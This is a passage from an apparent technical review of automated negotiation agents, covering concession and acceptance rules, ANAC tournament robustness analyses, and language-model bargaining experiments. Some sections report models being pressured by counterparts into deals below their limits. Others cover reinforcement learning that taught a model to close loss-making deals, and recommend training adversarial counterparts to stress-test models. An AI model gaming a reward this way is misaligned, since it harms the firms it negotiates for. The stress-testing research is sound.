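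The advice to concede slowly, and only in return for concessions, applies to language models with some changes. The argument for conceding slowly assumes private preferences and a deadline, which most negotiations between language models have, and the results of the largest experiment are consistent with it. The evidence for reciprocity is less direct, because none of these experiments tested a language model with and without a rule like MiCRO's. But language models have made the mistake that such a rule prevents, which is conceding to a counterpart that has offered nothing.

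MiCRO would need changes before a language model could use it, because it depends on long sessions. Agents in 2011 could exchange tens of thousands of offers in three minutes, whereas a conversation between language models may give each side six turns. In a domain with 390,625 outcomes, an agent that moves one place down its list at a time would still be asking for nearly everything after six turns. It has to take larger steps, which brings back the question of how large they should be, and the answer depends on the number of turns left.

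The agent also has to recognise what counts as a concession. In ANAC, a new offer is a new set of values, but in a conversation, a complaint, an apology or a new justification for the old price may also look like a concession. A model that responds to these by conceding gets nothing in return. It is safer to count only changes in the formal terms.

The link between toughness and failed deals is harder to apply to language models. MiCRO lost around 7% of its deals in three-party talks, against 1 to 2% for the softer agents, but among the five leading language models the toughest bargainer also closed the most deals. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* did find a trade-off when it changed the behaviour of individual models. Training small Qwen3 models on examples of patient bargaining roughly doubled their share of the gains but lowered their rate of deals.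 Even the toughest of the leading models may not have been tough enough to start losing deals as a result.

Firms that use the same model have a particular reason to care about reciprocity. In a market where a model often negotiates with copies of itself, what happened to HardHeaded in the Energy scenario, which the ranking leaves out, would be common. A model trained or instructed only to hold out could do well in tests against softer opponents but fail to reach agreement with its own copies.

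## Accepting, refusing and walking away

A concession rule determines what an agent proposes, but a deal closes only when one side accepts the other's proposal. An agent therefore needs a separate rule for when to accept, and with a poor one it can do badly even if it bids well. At the first ANAC, in 2010, Agent Smith finished last of seven because its acceptance rule had a bug.

### Rules for accepting

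*Effective Acceptance Conditions in Real-time Automated Negotiation* (Baarslag, Hindriks and Jonker, 2013) collects the acceptance rules that the 2010 entrants and several older agents used. The most common rule was to accept an offer at least as good as the one the agent would make next. Other agents compared the offer with their own previous offer or with a fixed threshold. Agent Smith also took the time into account.

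Suppose the buyer from the earlier example last proposed a low price with normal delivery, worth 0.85 to it, and is about to propose a low price with slow delivery, worth 0.70. The seller now offers a low price with slow delivery. The buyer accepts if it compares this offer with its own next proposal, but if it compares the offer with its previous proposal, it refuses and then proposes the same deal itself.

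Some agents loosen the comparison by scaling up the incoming offer's value or adding a small margin to it. If the buyer multiplies the value by 1.02 and adds 0.04, a middle price with fast delivery counts as 1.02 × 0.65 + 0.04 = 0.703. The buyer accepts it instead of holding out for 0.70.

Agents also combine acceptance rules. IAMhaggler accepted an offer worth at least 0.88, or one that came within about 2% of its own next or previous offer. Baarslag and colleagues designed a combination that changes near the deadline. For most of the session, the agent compares the opponent's offer only with its own next offer. After a set time, it also accepts an offer that matches the best one it has received over a past period as long as the time left. With 2% of the session left, for example, it considers offers from the previous 2%, assuming that the remaining offers will be similar.

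### How the rules compared

To test the rules separately from the bidding, Baarslag and colleagues took the bidding strategies of three strong 2010 agents and gave them 102 versions of these rules in turn. The opponents were all seven agents from 2010, with their ability to accept removed. Each version went through 2,520 three-minute sessions in four domains of 27 to 1,600 outcomes. These are some of the results:

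| Acceptance rule | Sessions with a deal | Average utility when there was a deal | Average utility overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 0.90 | 36% | 0.952 | 0.343 |
| Threshold of 0.55 | 92% | 0.671 | 0.619 |
| Threshold of 0.20 | 100% | 0.492 | 0.492 |
| Anything after 95% of the time | 100% | 0.648 | 0.648 |
| Own previous offer | 80% | 0.851 | 0.680 |
| Own next offer | 81% | 0.843 | 0.683 |
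| Own next offer, loosened as above | 89% | 0.830 | 0.737 |
| Combination, best recent offer after 98% | 100% | 0.764 | 0.762 |
| Combination, best offer so far after 99% | 93% | 0.796 | 0.737 |

A selective agent gets better deals but fewer of them. The best acceptance threshold on average, 0.55, still did worse than basing the decision on the next offer, partly because the best threshold varies by domain. It was about 0.6 in a negotiation over bicycle parts and between 0.7 and 0.8 in one over groceries.

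The next-offer rule failed in about a fifth of sessions because it relies on the bidding strategy to concede in time. If neither side concedes enough, the agent lets the deadline pass. The combination reached agreement in nearly all of those sessions and also beat the agents' original acceptance rules, which averaged 0.737.

The experiment favoured rules that always reach a deal. The opponents could not accept offers, so every agreement depended on the agent under test. Failing to agree scored zero, so even the worst deal was no worse than none. There was also no discount to penalise waiting.

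### How good an offer has to be

An agent that knows the number of rounds can calculate its threshold for accepting an offer. *Accepting Optimally in Automated Negotiation with Incomplete Information* (Baarslag and Hindriks, 2013) treats acceptance as an optimal stopping problem, in which someone sees options one at a time and cannot go back to an earlier one. The paper begins with an opponent that makes random offers, with every utility from 0 to 1 equally likely.

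With no offers left to come, the agent should accept anything, because failure pays zero. With one left, refusing is worth 0.5 on average, so it should accept 0.5 or more. With two left, the next offer will be above 0.5 half the time, with an average of 0.75. Otherwise the agent will refuse and expect 0.5 from the last offer. Refusing now is therefore worth 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.625. In general, if v(j) is the lowest offer to accept with j offers still to come:

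v(0) = 0 and v(j) = ½ + ½ × v(j − 1)²

The threshold is 0.695 with three offers to come, 0.861 with ten and 0.981 with a hundred. If the agent has an alternative worth 0.3, the calculation starts from 0.3 instead of 0, which raises the threshold to 0.545 with one offer to come and 0.649 with two. A good alternative sets the agent's minimum at the end and also justifies being more selective throughout the session.

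Real opponents' offers can look random to an agent whose preferences they don't know, even though they aren't. In ANAC 2011, only a quarter of moves gave the other side a better offer than the previous one. Against a random bidder, agents using these thresholds did significantly better than all the 2010 and 2011 entrants, in sessions of both 10 and 100 rounds. However, the calculation assumes that the opponent's offers don't depend on the agent's behavior, which is wrong when the opponent is deliberately waiting.

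### Waiting for the other side to give in

If the buyer accepts anything once 95% of the time has passed, a seller that keeps repeating its favourite outcome, a high price with slow delivery, gets 1.00. The buyer gets 0.00, when it could have had 0.30 by leaving.

If the buyer accepts only offers worth more than its reservation value of 0.30, it avoids the loss, but the seller still gets most of the gain. The seller can offer the middle price with slow delivery, which is worth 0.35 to the buyer. That deal gives the buyer 7% of its possible gain and the seller 71% of its own. A low price with slow delivery would give them 57% and 43%.

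The best combination rule in the experiment has the same weakness. If the seller repeats an offer worth 0.35, that offer is the best recent one, so the buyer accepts it near the deadline. Baarslag and colleagues did not test the rule against an opponent designed to exploit it.

The buyer could instead refuse anything below 0.50. The seller's best deal under this condition is a low price with slow delivery, worth 0.60 to the seller and 0.70 to the buyer. A seller that knows about the condition and prefers 0.60 to no deal will agree. If the seller never gives way, the buyer ends with 0.30 instead of 0.35. In a single session with a stranger, the buyer doesn't know which kind of seller it faces, and the seller doesn't know whether the buyer will refuse.

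If the deal and the alternative keep their value over time, the buyer gains nothing by leaving early, because it can wait and still take its alternative at the deadline. Baarslag and colleagues point out that this changes when both lose value over time. Under the harshest discount of the 2011 final, an alternative worth 0.30 at the start would be worth 0.20 halfway through and 0.13 at the deadline. A buyer that expects no acceptable offer should therefore leave at once.

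### Bad rules and bad arithmetic

A competition agent accepts a bad deal because of how it was programmed. It calculates an offer's utility from stored numbers, and the result is the same whatever the counterpart does. It may still accept an offer worth 0.00 because its programmer set it to accept any offer late in the session. Agent Smith's fault was a bug, which a programmer can find and only has to fix once.

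A language model may have to work out an offer's value as it writes its reply. It can make an arithmetic mistake, overlook its limit, or calculate correctly and still accept an offer worse than its limit.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* measured how often models accept a contract that loses money. In its simulated supply chain, a seller with a production cost of $30 a unit bargained with a buyer that resold the goods for $60. They had ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment, and each earned zero profit if they reached no deal. Only the buyer knew whether demand would average 40 or 80 units. The prompts gave both sides the profit formulas and told them to reject any offer with a negative profit.

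Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba each played 240 games against copies of themselves. At least one side accepted a loss in 36.2% of deals between copies of GPT-4o-mini, 20.0% for Qwen2.5-14B and 2.9% for Gemini-2.5-Flash. The rate was 0.6% across the three mid-tier models and zero for the three flagships, GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro and Qwen3-Max. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B were the only models without a reasoning mode, but they were also the oldest, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of reasoning from that of general progress.

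Buyers accepted a loss in 5.1% of deals and sellers in 1.4%, probably because the buyer's calculation is harder. The seller only has to check that the payment covers $30 a unit. Suppose a buyer orders 40 units for $2,300 to sell at $60 each, and demand is normally distributed with a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 10. The buyer should expect to sell only about 36 units, because it has unsold stock when demand is below 40 and cannot sell more than 40 when demand is above it. Its expected revenue is about $2,160, so it should expect to lose about $140. A buyer that simply multiplied 40 by $60 would expect revenue of $2,400 and accept the contract as profitable.

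### Accepting too late

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, the models lost more value by taking too long to agree than by accepting loss-making deals. The study compared them with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which each side does the best it can given its beliefs and updates those beliefs rationally from the other's moves. The parties agree after 1.25 rounds on average in that equilibrium, but the models took 2.98. They captured 95.4% of the possible gains when delay didn't affect the deal's value, but only 66.2% when each round reduced it, compared with 96.4% in equilibrium.

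Sellers' opening offers caused part of the delay. On average they proposed 60.5 units, which was about halfway between the two demand levels and suited to neither. In equilibrium, the seller makes an offer that a high-demand buyer accepts at once and a low-demand buyer answers with a counteroffer.

The flagship models took 3.25 rounds, compared with 2.75 for the oldest models. Qwen3-Max captured 98.7% of the gains without discounting and 50.8% with it. The discounts were severe, with some parties losing 60% of a deal's value every round, while a real exchange between language models takes seconds. The figures are therefore a poor guide to actual losses, but they show that a model that avoids bad deals may still be slow to close good ones.

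The stated cost of delay also strongly affected how the gains were split. Buyers received 40.2% of the gains when they were much less patient than the seller and 70.9% when the seller was less patient. A firm can therefore influence the result by telling its agent that delay costs more or less than it does. When delay cost the firm little, all nine models did best as sellers, on average, if the prompt gave the true figure. Five of them did better as buyers if the prompt exaggerated it. Both sides saw the stated figures, so these results may not apply when a firm keeps its urgency private.

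### Losses that the counterpart brings about

Average error rates can hide a weakness that appears only against some counterparts. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, the five models bargained over 600 items. For 200 of these, the seller's lowest acceptable price was above the buyer's highest, so the only sensible result was no deal. Each agent had instructions to recall its limit and calculate its utility before deciding, and a command for ending the talks.

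Buyers almost never accepted a loss on these items. Averaged across buyers, sellers' rates ranged from zero for OpenAI's o3 to 2.3% for GPT-4.1. But against o3 as the buyer, GPT-4.1 sold below its limit in 11.5% of sessions and Gemini-2.5-Flash in 9.5%. Each pairing had 200 sessions, so GPT-4.1 accepted 23 such deals from o3, and its 2.3% average implies that it accepted none in 800 sessions with the other four buyers. By the same arithmetic, Gemini-2.5-Flash accepted 19 from o3 and none from the others, so a test without o3 as a buyer would have found no such deals by either model.

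Sellers in this experiment only had to compare two prices, so pressure from the counterpart is a more likely explanation than miscalculation. All five models had the same prompt, which recommended pressure tactics, but o3 was evidently better at applying them. Alternatively, some sellers may have accepted a low price in return for a side offer, which agents could attach to a price but the scoring did not include.

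When a worthwhile deal existed, each model accepted a loss in under 1% of sessions. Missed deals were more common, reaching 13.6% for Gemini-2.5-Flash as the buyer. A firm that checked only whether its agent stayed within its limit would overlook most of these failures.

### Training a model to close deals

The training experiments in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* show how a model can learn to accept losses. In the first stage, imitating examples of patient bargaining made small Qwen3 models more selective. The 8-billion-parameter model, as a seller against GPT-4.1, went from accepting impossible deals in 4.0% of sessions to 0.5%. The 14-billion-parameter model became too selective, and its rate of worthwhile deals as a seller fell from 97.3% to 49.3%.

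The second stage used reinforcement learning, in which the model bargained against GPT-4.1 and received a reward for each result. This restored the larger seller's deal rate to 99.0%, but the share of the gains fell back to about its starting level. The smaller seller again accepted impossible deals in 4.0% of sessions against GPT-4.1. Against o3-mini, which it had not faced in training, the rate rose to 6.5%, higher than before any training. The larger seller's rate stayed at or below 0.25% throughout.

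The cause was the reward, which was based partly on the model's share of the gains. That share counted as zero if there was no deal and also if the model accepted a loss. Another part of the reward penalised inconsistency, such as accepting an offer worse than one the model had already refused, but it did not penalise selling below the limit. A seller that correctly walked away could therefore earn the same reward as one that sold at a loss. Because the model could only earn a share of the gains by closing a deal, it learned to close. The paper proposes an explicit penalty for deals beyond the limit.

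### Have stronger models outgrown the problem?

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* cites Davidson and colleagues (2024), who found that models often accepted clearly inferior offers. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* cites Zhu and colleagues (2025) on losses in consumer bargaining. Newer models may no longer make such mistakes.

The supply-chain results largely support the objection for ordinary negotiations. The three flagships accepted no loss-making deals in 720 games against themselves, which rules out a rate much above 0.4%. When they played one another, they made three loss-making deals in 1,440, all with Qwen3-Max as the seller. This rate of about 0.2% is small but still a concern for a firm that signs contracts automatically, since it means about 200 bad contracts in every 100,000.

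The results are less reassuring when the counterpart is trying to cause the mistake. Gemini-2.5-Flash accepted losses in 2.9% of its supply-chain deals with itself, but in 9.5% of its sessions with o3 when no good deal was possible. The two tasks differ, so the figures are not directly comparable, but GPT-4.1's results in the second experiment also depended on the counterpart. Neither study tested a flagship model of the GPT-5.2 generation against an agent trained to make it break its limit, so the objection is untested for that case and for models released since.

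A negotiator that respects its limit can still get poor terms. Qwen3-Max rarely accepted a loss, but it kept only 27.3% of the gains when it sold to the other two flagships, while Gemini-3-Pro kept 47.9% as a seller.

### Acceptance rules for language models

Language-model negotiators can use the rule of comparing an incoming offer with one's own next offer, but with changes. Offers need formal terms whose value the agent can calculate, and the agent's next offer must not vary erratically. A model that withdraws its own concessions, as GPT-4o-mini did, would do better to compare the incoming offer with the one it has already made that is worst for itself, as MiCRO can.

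The best combination rule in the competition experiments would need changes to work in a short conversation. It estimates the final offers from recent ones, but the last 2% of a ten-round conversation contains no offers. The optimal stopping calculation suits a short conversation better because it uses the number of offers left. It still needs a reasonable estimate of what those offers will be, and its value for language models is untested.

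The warning against accepting anything at the deadline follows from the payoffs, so it applies equally to language models, including one whose prompt says that any deal is better than none. The competitions offer no comparable evidence on how to make an agent respect its reservation value under pressure, because their programs can check offers against it exactly. A language-model negotiator has the same protection only if separate code makes the check.

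## Robustness: why the tournament winner may not be the safest choice

When no good deal was possible, GPT-4.1 sold below its limit only to o3. Every negotiator's score depends on its opponents, and a tournament average hides the differences. Anyone choosing a negotiator also needs to know how much worse it would do against different opponents. Researchers measure this in several ways, and these measures often rank different agents highest.

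### Four measures

ANAC normally ranks agents by their average score against a pool of opponents. This average predicts an agent's future results well if the agent keeps facing the same opponents, each equally often.

The worst score is the agent's lowest result against any member of the pool. It matters more than the average to a user who may have to deal with the same counterpart repeatedly.

An agent is exploitable if it scores below its average against a counterpart that knows which agent it faces and plays its best reply, the strategy that earns the counterpart the most. If one side's gain were always the other's loss, the best reply would also give the agent its worst score. In a negotiation it may not, because both sides lose when they fail to agree. An opponent that blocks every deal may give the agent its worst score without earning anything itself, so a counterpart trying to maximize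 its own score would not do this.

In a meta-game, each player chooses an agent to bargain for it, and the payoffs come from running the agents against each other. A combination of agents is stable, or an empirical equilibrium, if no player could do significantly better by switching to another agent in the pool while the others keep theirs.

Three finalists from ANAC 2011 are an example. Each row shows what one agent earned. The scores come from Baarslag and colleagues, who also ran each agent against a copy of itself.

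| Agent | Against AgentK2 | Against Gahboninho | Against Nice Tit-for-Tat | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentK2 | 0.710 | 0.633 | 0.793 | 0.712 | 0.633 |
| Gahboninho | 0.744 | 0.713 | 0.728 | 0.728 | 0.713 |
| Nice Tit-for-Tat | 0.683 | 0.716 | 0.634 | 0.678 | 0.634 |

Gahboninho has the highest average score and the highest minimum score. The best reply to Gahboninho, meaning the strategy that scores highest against it, is Nice Tit-for-Tat. That still leaves Gahboninho with 0.728, so it loses nothing. AgentK2 is easier to exploit, since the best reply to it, Gahboninho, holds it to 0.633, which is 0.079 below its average.

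Yet no pair of these agents is an equilibrium, not even two Gahboninhos. Suppose one player uses Gahboninho and the other uses Nice Tit-for-Tat. The first player can raise its score from 0.728 to 0.793 by switching to AgentK2. The second player then does better with Gahboninho, which earns 0.744 against AgentK2 instead of 0.683. That leaves the first player with 0.633, so it switches to Nice Tit-for-Tat for 0.716, and the players are back at the original pair with their roles reversed. This is a best-reply cycle, a set of combinations in which, as in rock, paper, scissors, somebody always wants to switch but the best switches never lead out of the set.

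The basin of attraction of an equilibrium or a cycle is the share of starting combinations that lead to it through a series of best switches. A large basin suggests that players would reach that equilibrium or cycle from many starting points. In the example, all six possible pairs lead into the cycle, so its basin is 100%.

Small differences can change such a result. If two Gahboninhos earned 0.720 from each other instead of 0.713, neither player would gain by switching. The cycle would disappear, and all six pairs would lead to both players using Gahboninho.

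### The 2011 finalists as a meta-game

Baarslag and colleagues ran this analysis for all eight finalists, counting a switch only if the improvement was statistically significant. With two players, there are 36 possible pairs of agents. None was stable, and every sequence of switches led to the cycle among AgentK2, Gahboninho and Nice Tit-for-Tat.

HardHeaded, the tournament winner, is not in the cycle because it was never the best reply to any of those three agents. It came close each time. Against AgentK2, for example, it earned 0.732, while Gahboninho earned 0.744. HardHeaded won the tournament by doing nearly as well as possible against almost everyone, but a best-reply analysis counts only the top scorer against each opponent.

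By two of the other measures, HardHeaded was a safe choice. Its lowest score against any other finalist was 0.669, higher than any other agent's lowest score. It was also hard to exploit, since the agent that scored highest against it, TheNegotiator, earned 0.651 while HardHeaded earned 0.783. HardHeaded did badly only against a copy of itself, scoring 0.576.

A tournament has more than two players, so Baarslag and colleagues also studied eight-player tournaments in which several players could use the same agent. They could calculate the scores without running these tournaments, because a player's score is its average against the other seven and they already had the result for every pair of agents.

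When players could choose only from the top three agents, their switches led to one of two equilibria. In 92% of cases, all eight players ended up using Gahboninho. In the other 8%, six used HardHeaded and two used IAMhaggler2011.

When players could choose any of the eight agents, 6,435 tournaments were possible. Only one was an equilibrium, with seven players using Gahboninho and one using Nice Tit-for-Tat. One player benefits from using Nice Tit-for-Tat because it earns 0.716 against Gahboninho, slightly more than the 0.713 another Gahboninho would earn. A second player has no reason to switch, because two Nice Tit-for-Tat agents earn only 0.634 against each other.

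Only 37% of tournaments led to this equilibrium. The other 63% led to a cycle in which HardHeaded had the highest score in every tournament. Baarslag and colleagues concluded that Gahboninho was robust because it appeared in most of the stable combinations. That conclusion is reasonable, but the 92% figure overstates the case for Gahboninho because it depends on excluding five of the eight agents.

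The stable combinations also varied by scenario. In Energy, where two copies of HardHeaded could not agree, every path led to seven players using Gahboninho and one using HardHeaded. HardHeaded won those tournaments, but a second player would have done worse by switching to it. In Grocery, where many possible deals are poor for both parties, 54% of starting points led to everyone using IAMhaggler2011, which searched more patiently for deals that suited both sides.

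### Nineteen agents in 2022

*Learning in automated negotiation* (Renting, 2025) describes a larger test, the 2022 main league, in which 19 agents each met every other agent 50 times in a row. Every session had a new, randomly generated scenario with roughly 200 to 10,000 outcomes. The two agents had 60 seconds to agree, and both scored zero if they failed. They knew their opponent's name and could save data between sessions.

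DreamTeam109Agent won the official ranking with an average of 0.7247, just ahead of ChargingBoul with 0.7238. For the later analysis, Renting let one team fix the bugs in its entry, LuckyAgent2022, and reran the tournament with five times as many sessions. ChargingBoul came first, LuckyAgent2022 rose from outside the top five to second, and DreamTeam109Agent came third. The official margin was so small that chance alone might have reversed the top two places, but repairing LuckyAgent2022 also changed the average of every agent that met it.

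Renting then worked out who would have won if only some of the agents had entered. The 19 agents can form 524,268 groups of two or more, and every agent won some of them. ChargingBoul won about 179,000, or two-thirds of the groups that included it. GEAAgent, second from last in the full field, won 50. Some groups have only two or three members, so a weak agent's occasional win does not mean it could have won a normal tournament. The results near the top are more informative. SuperAgent, fourth in the rerun, won about 90,000 groups, while the official winner won only 58,000.

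### The best equilibrium and the worst score

Renting also treated the results as a meta-game between two players, each choosing one of the 19 agents. The game had two equilibria in which each player used a single agent. In one, both used SuperAgent and earned 0.767. In the other, both used MiCRO, the strategy that makes the smallest possible concession in reply to each new offer, and earned 0.820.

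MiCRO came only tenth in the rerun, with an average of 0.640. When it reached a deal, it earned about 0.90, compared with 0.83 for ChargingBoul, but it reached one in only 71% of its sessions, compared with 89% for ChargingBoul. Renting found that MiCRO did well against competitive opponents but often failed to exploit weaker ones or to agree with them. Those failures hardly matter in a meta-game where players choose good agents, because nobody would use the weaker ones.

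Renting's scores for every pair of agents allow a comparison on all four measures:

| Agent | Average score | Worst score | Score against the counterpart's best reply | Stable with its own copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChargingBoul | 0.739 | 0.427 | 0.764 | No |
| DreamTeam109Agent | 0.721 | 0.435 | 0.445 | No |
| SuperAgent | 0.721 | 0.402 | 0.767 | Yes |
| RGAgent | 0.707 | 0.465 | 0.746 | No |
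| MiCRO | 0.640 | 0.104 | 0.820 | Yes |

ChargingBoul had the best average score, but RGAgent, fifth on average, had the highest minimum score of all 19 agents. MiCRO scored highest when counterparts chose their best reply to each agent, since the best reply to MiCRO was another MiCRO.

The official winner, DreamTeam109Agent, was by far the easiest of these five to exploit. The best reply to it was SmartAgent, which finished last in the tournament but earned 0.921 against DreamTeam109Agent and left it with 0.445. This is likely because DreamTeam109Agent accepts any offer when it estimates that it has reached the last round, a rule the previous section warned against. It also becomes less demanding towards an opponent after poor results. Few other entrants took full advantage of this, so DreamTeam109Agent still did well on average.

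ChargingBoul's instability is much less serious. A player facing ChargingBoul earns 0.809 by also using ChargingBoul and 0.822 by using MiCRO, so it gains only 0.013 by switching. The equilibrium test shows whether a player would gain by switching, but not whether the gain is large enough to matter.

Conversely, MiCRO is stable but can do very badly. It earned 0.104 against ProcrastinAgent, which earned only 0.085, because the two failed to agree in most of their sessions, perhaps because MiCRO stops conceding when it receives no new offers. A counterpart choosing for its own benefit would never use ProcrastinAgent against MiCRO, but an equilibrium offers no protection against counterparts that are badly designed or don't know whom they are facing.

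A user who expects only good choices still has to guess which of the two equilibria the others will choose. If one player uses MiCRO and the other uses SuperAgent, they earn 0.657 and 0.607, less than in either equilibrium. If a share p of counterparts use MiCRO and the rest use SuperAgent, a player should choose MiCRO when:

0.820p + 0.657(1 − p) > 0.607p + 0.767(1 − p)

This holds when p is above 0.34. MiCRO is therefore the better choice only if a substantial share of negotiators already use it, even though everyone would be better off if they all did.

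### Why neither ranking is enough

Renting is sceptical of both ways of judging the agents. An average treats all opponents as equally likely, including poor ones that nobody would use after seeing the results. The mix of entrants can also decide which style wins. A softer agent can win when most entrants refuse to concede, because it at least gets deals, while a tough agent can exploit the soft entrants when they are the majority.

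Equilibrium analysis assumes that players are perfectly rational and know the payoffs of the whole game. It covers only the agents in the pool, although people could write countless others. A game may also have several equilibria, and some may heavily favour one player.

Renting also looked for a better method but did not find one. Elo ratings assume that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C, but the 2011 cycle shows how that can fail. They also change when someone enters copies of an existing agent. Nash averaging works only when one side's gain is the other's loss. The rankings from α-rank changed with a setting that the analyst has to choose.

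The ranking also depends on the scenarios. DreamTeam109Agent came first in the scenarios with the strongest conflict of interests but seventh in those with the weakest. Across all agents, 93% of sessions with little conflict ended in a deal, compared with 68% of those with a lot. An agent's record in easy negotiations may therefore be a poor guide to its results in hard ones.

### Language models in a meta-game

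*Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining* (Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues, 2025) applied this kind of analysis to language models. Nine variants of language models, agents trained by reinforcement learning and simple coded strategies divided items that each side valued differently. The researchers estimated the equilibria and compared the agents on fairness, total value and regret, which is how much a player loses by not using the best available agent.

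OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o had the lowest exploitability and the best balance between fairness and total value. Newer models have replaced both, so this ranking is out of date. The more lasting result is that one of the coded strategies, a rigid agent called Tough, exposed systematic weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude models. Any hard bargainer will reduce its opponents' scores, but Tough affected some models more than others. A pool of only language models would have missed this if none of them bargained as rigidly.

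*Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran more than 5,000 games with over 30 models. More capable models created more total value and took more from weaker counterparts. A model's average score therefore depends heavily on whether its opponents are stronger or weaker. A model that looks like a tough bargainer at launch may do much worse against newer models a year later, even though it has not changed.

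New models can also affect a market indirectly. *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) uses about 80,000 recorded games between 13 language models to build meta-games in which two players, Alice and Bob, each choose a model to bargain, trade or persuade for them. A regulator chooses the rules, such as whether the models may exchange messages, to make the results as fair or as efficient as possible.

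Shapira and colleagues describe a "Poisoned Apple" effect, in which a player can gain by releasing a model that nobody uses. In one example, Alice and Bob earn 0.49 and 0.50 until Alice releases a new model. Under the existing rules, Alice would use it and the outcome would become less fair, so the regulator changes the rules. Neither player wants the new model under the new rules, but Alice now earns 0.52 and Bob 0.46.

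In more than 50,000 comparisons of payoffs with and without a new model, this effect appeared in up to about three in ten of the cases where one player gained and the other lost. It became more common when the regulator could ban one model. In bargaining games with a regulator that aimed for fairness, the rate rose from 25.0% to 40.6%.

The effect depends on a regulator that recalculates the equilibrium and changes the rules in response. Shapira and colleagues do not claim that the effect has happened in a real market. If the rules are fixed, adding an agent that nobody would gain by using does not change an existing equilibrium. Still, after 43% to 53% of releases, the regulator's earlier rules were no longer the best ones. A trading platform that sets its rules by testing today's models would have to repeat the tests as new models appear.

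### When both sides use the same model

Each ANAC entrant appears once in the field, so the official rankings don't show what happens when one agent becomes popular. The payoffs from 2011, when HardHeaded finished only narrowly ahead of Gahboninho, give some idea. If some of an agent's counterparts were its own copies and the rest were an even mix of the other finalists, HardHeaded would lose its lead once copies made up about 6% of the counterparts. If half were copies, HardHeaded would average 0.66 and Gahboninho 0.73.

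A popular language model could easily negotiate against copies of itself more often than that. Its developer therefore needs to know how well it reaches agreements with them, which many experiments already measure.

Testing a model against a copy of itself cannot show whether others can exploit it. When the two copies agree on a price, every dollar the buyer overpays goes to the seller, so a model that always gave in as a buyer would look excellent as a seller. The combined score measures only how much value the two copies created together. This limitation applies to most of the supply-chain results in the previous section.

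Popularity also gives counterparts more reason to exploit a language model. ANAC entrants have little reason to write a strategy to beat one rival, because it would help in only a small part of the tournament. A counterpart that often meets the same model has much more to gain from practising against it. The best result that any strategy in a fixed pool gets against the model may therefore greatly understate what a determined counterpart could achieve.

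In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, a 30-billion-parameter buyer trained to bargain earned more than twice the surplus that GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.1 earned in the same task. It also did well against stronger sellers that it had not met in training. A seller tested only against leading models that had not been trained to bargain would have looked much safer than it was. The result may still understate the risk to a particular seller, because the buyer was not trained separately against each new one.

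Two agents that use the same model can still behave differently if their prompts differ. Smithline and colleagues found that adding strategic guidance to the prompt step by step reduced blatant mistakes. A firm should therefore test the model with the prompt it will use. Different prompts may protect users from some attacks on the model, but nobody has measured how much variety they add in a meta-game.

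### What to test a language model against

The competitions show that a ranking by average score depends on the pool of opponents, and that the winner may be easy to exploit or may fail against copies of itself. This lesson also applies to language models, because it follows from how negotiation scores arise, whether or not the agents use words. Experiments on language models are consistent with it. Exploitability takes a different form, however, because a counterpart can prepare for a particular language model. The evidence for particular strategies is weaker. Gahboninho and MiCRO each did well in one pool, but no one has tested whether a language model following either strategy would be stable among other language models.

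Tests of a language-model negotiator should include matches against copies of itself and other leading models, with the negotiator playing both buyer and seller. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* argues for such a round robin because it can show which models cause others to accept losses.

The pool should also include simple coded strategies, such as a Hardliner, an early conceder and MiCRO. They need little computing power and behave more consistently than a language model told to be stubborn. Their behaviour also doesn't change over the years, so testers can compare a new model with an old one even after the old counterparts are no longer available.

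Simulated counterparts with known preferences make it easier to find the cause of a bad result. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) tests models against six families of such counterparts. Fixed rules determine the counterparts' moves, and a separate component puts those moves into words. Every model faces the same reservation values, levels of urgency and opening demands. Each model also reports its estimate of the counterpart's hidden type, so a tester can tell whether the estimate was wrong or the model bargained badly despite a correct one. But because the rules are set in advance, the counterparts cannot look for a particular model's weaknesses.

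A tester can look for those weaknesses by training a counterpart to maximize its own profit against the model. The tester should also train a second counterpart to make the model break its limit, since the most profitable strategy may not cause the most serious failures. The tester has to repeat the training after a major update to the model, because the old counterparts may no longer be close to a best reply to the new version.

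Models that will negotiate with people should be tested with people. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compared 216 people with several leading language models and with statistical agents designed for the task. The people and the language models earned similar totals within their own groups but traded differently. The statistical agents earned the most, although others often rejected their aggressive proposals. Good results against language models therefore don't guarantee good results against people or specialised programs.

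An agent's results can depend as much on supply and demand as on its opponents. In the freight market that de Avila-Armenta and colleagues studied, shippers negotiated with several carriers at once and preferred the cheapest agreement. A carrier could bargain successfully for a high price and then lose the job to a cheaper rival. One agent had trained only in isolated negotiations. As a carrier, it beat all eight rivals when carriers were scarce, but when shippers were scarce, the share of negotiations that won it a job fell from 62% to 16%. A second version, trained against rivals, kept winning matches in more than 91% of cases, yet as a shipper it earned less than all eight rivals in two of the three market conditions. The researchers traced this to a difference between the data it received in training and in the tournament. No type of agent came first in every condition and role.

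Tests also need enough sessions with each counterpart to catch rare failures. If a model makes no serious mistake in 3,000 independent sessions, the tester can be about 95% confident that the true rate of such mistakes is below 0.1%. Splitting those sessions evenly among 30 counterparts leaves only 100 with each, which rules out only rates above about 3% for any one of them. The counterparts that seem most likely to cause serious mistakes should therefore get more sessions.

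Testers should publish the score for every pair of negotiators and each role, as well as the overall average. A firm that makes thousands of small purchases can then weight the results by the counterparts it expects to meet, while a firm negotiating one large contract can look first at the model's worst results.

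## Opponent models: what they infer and what they are worth

Testers can choose an agent's counterparts, but the agent usually knows only what its opponent model can infer about them. The model is useful only if its estimates are accurate and the agent gets better deals by relying on them.

### What an agent can try to learn

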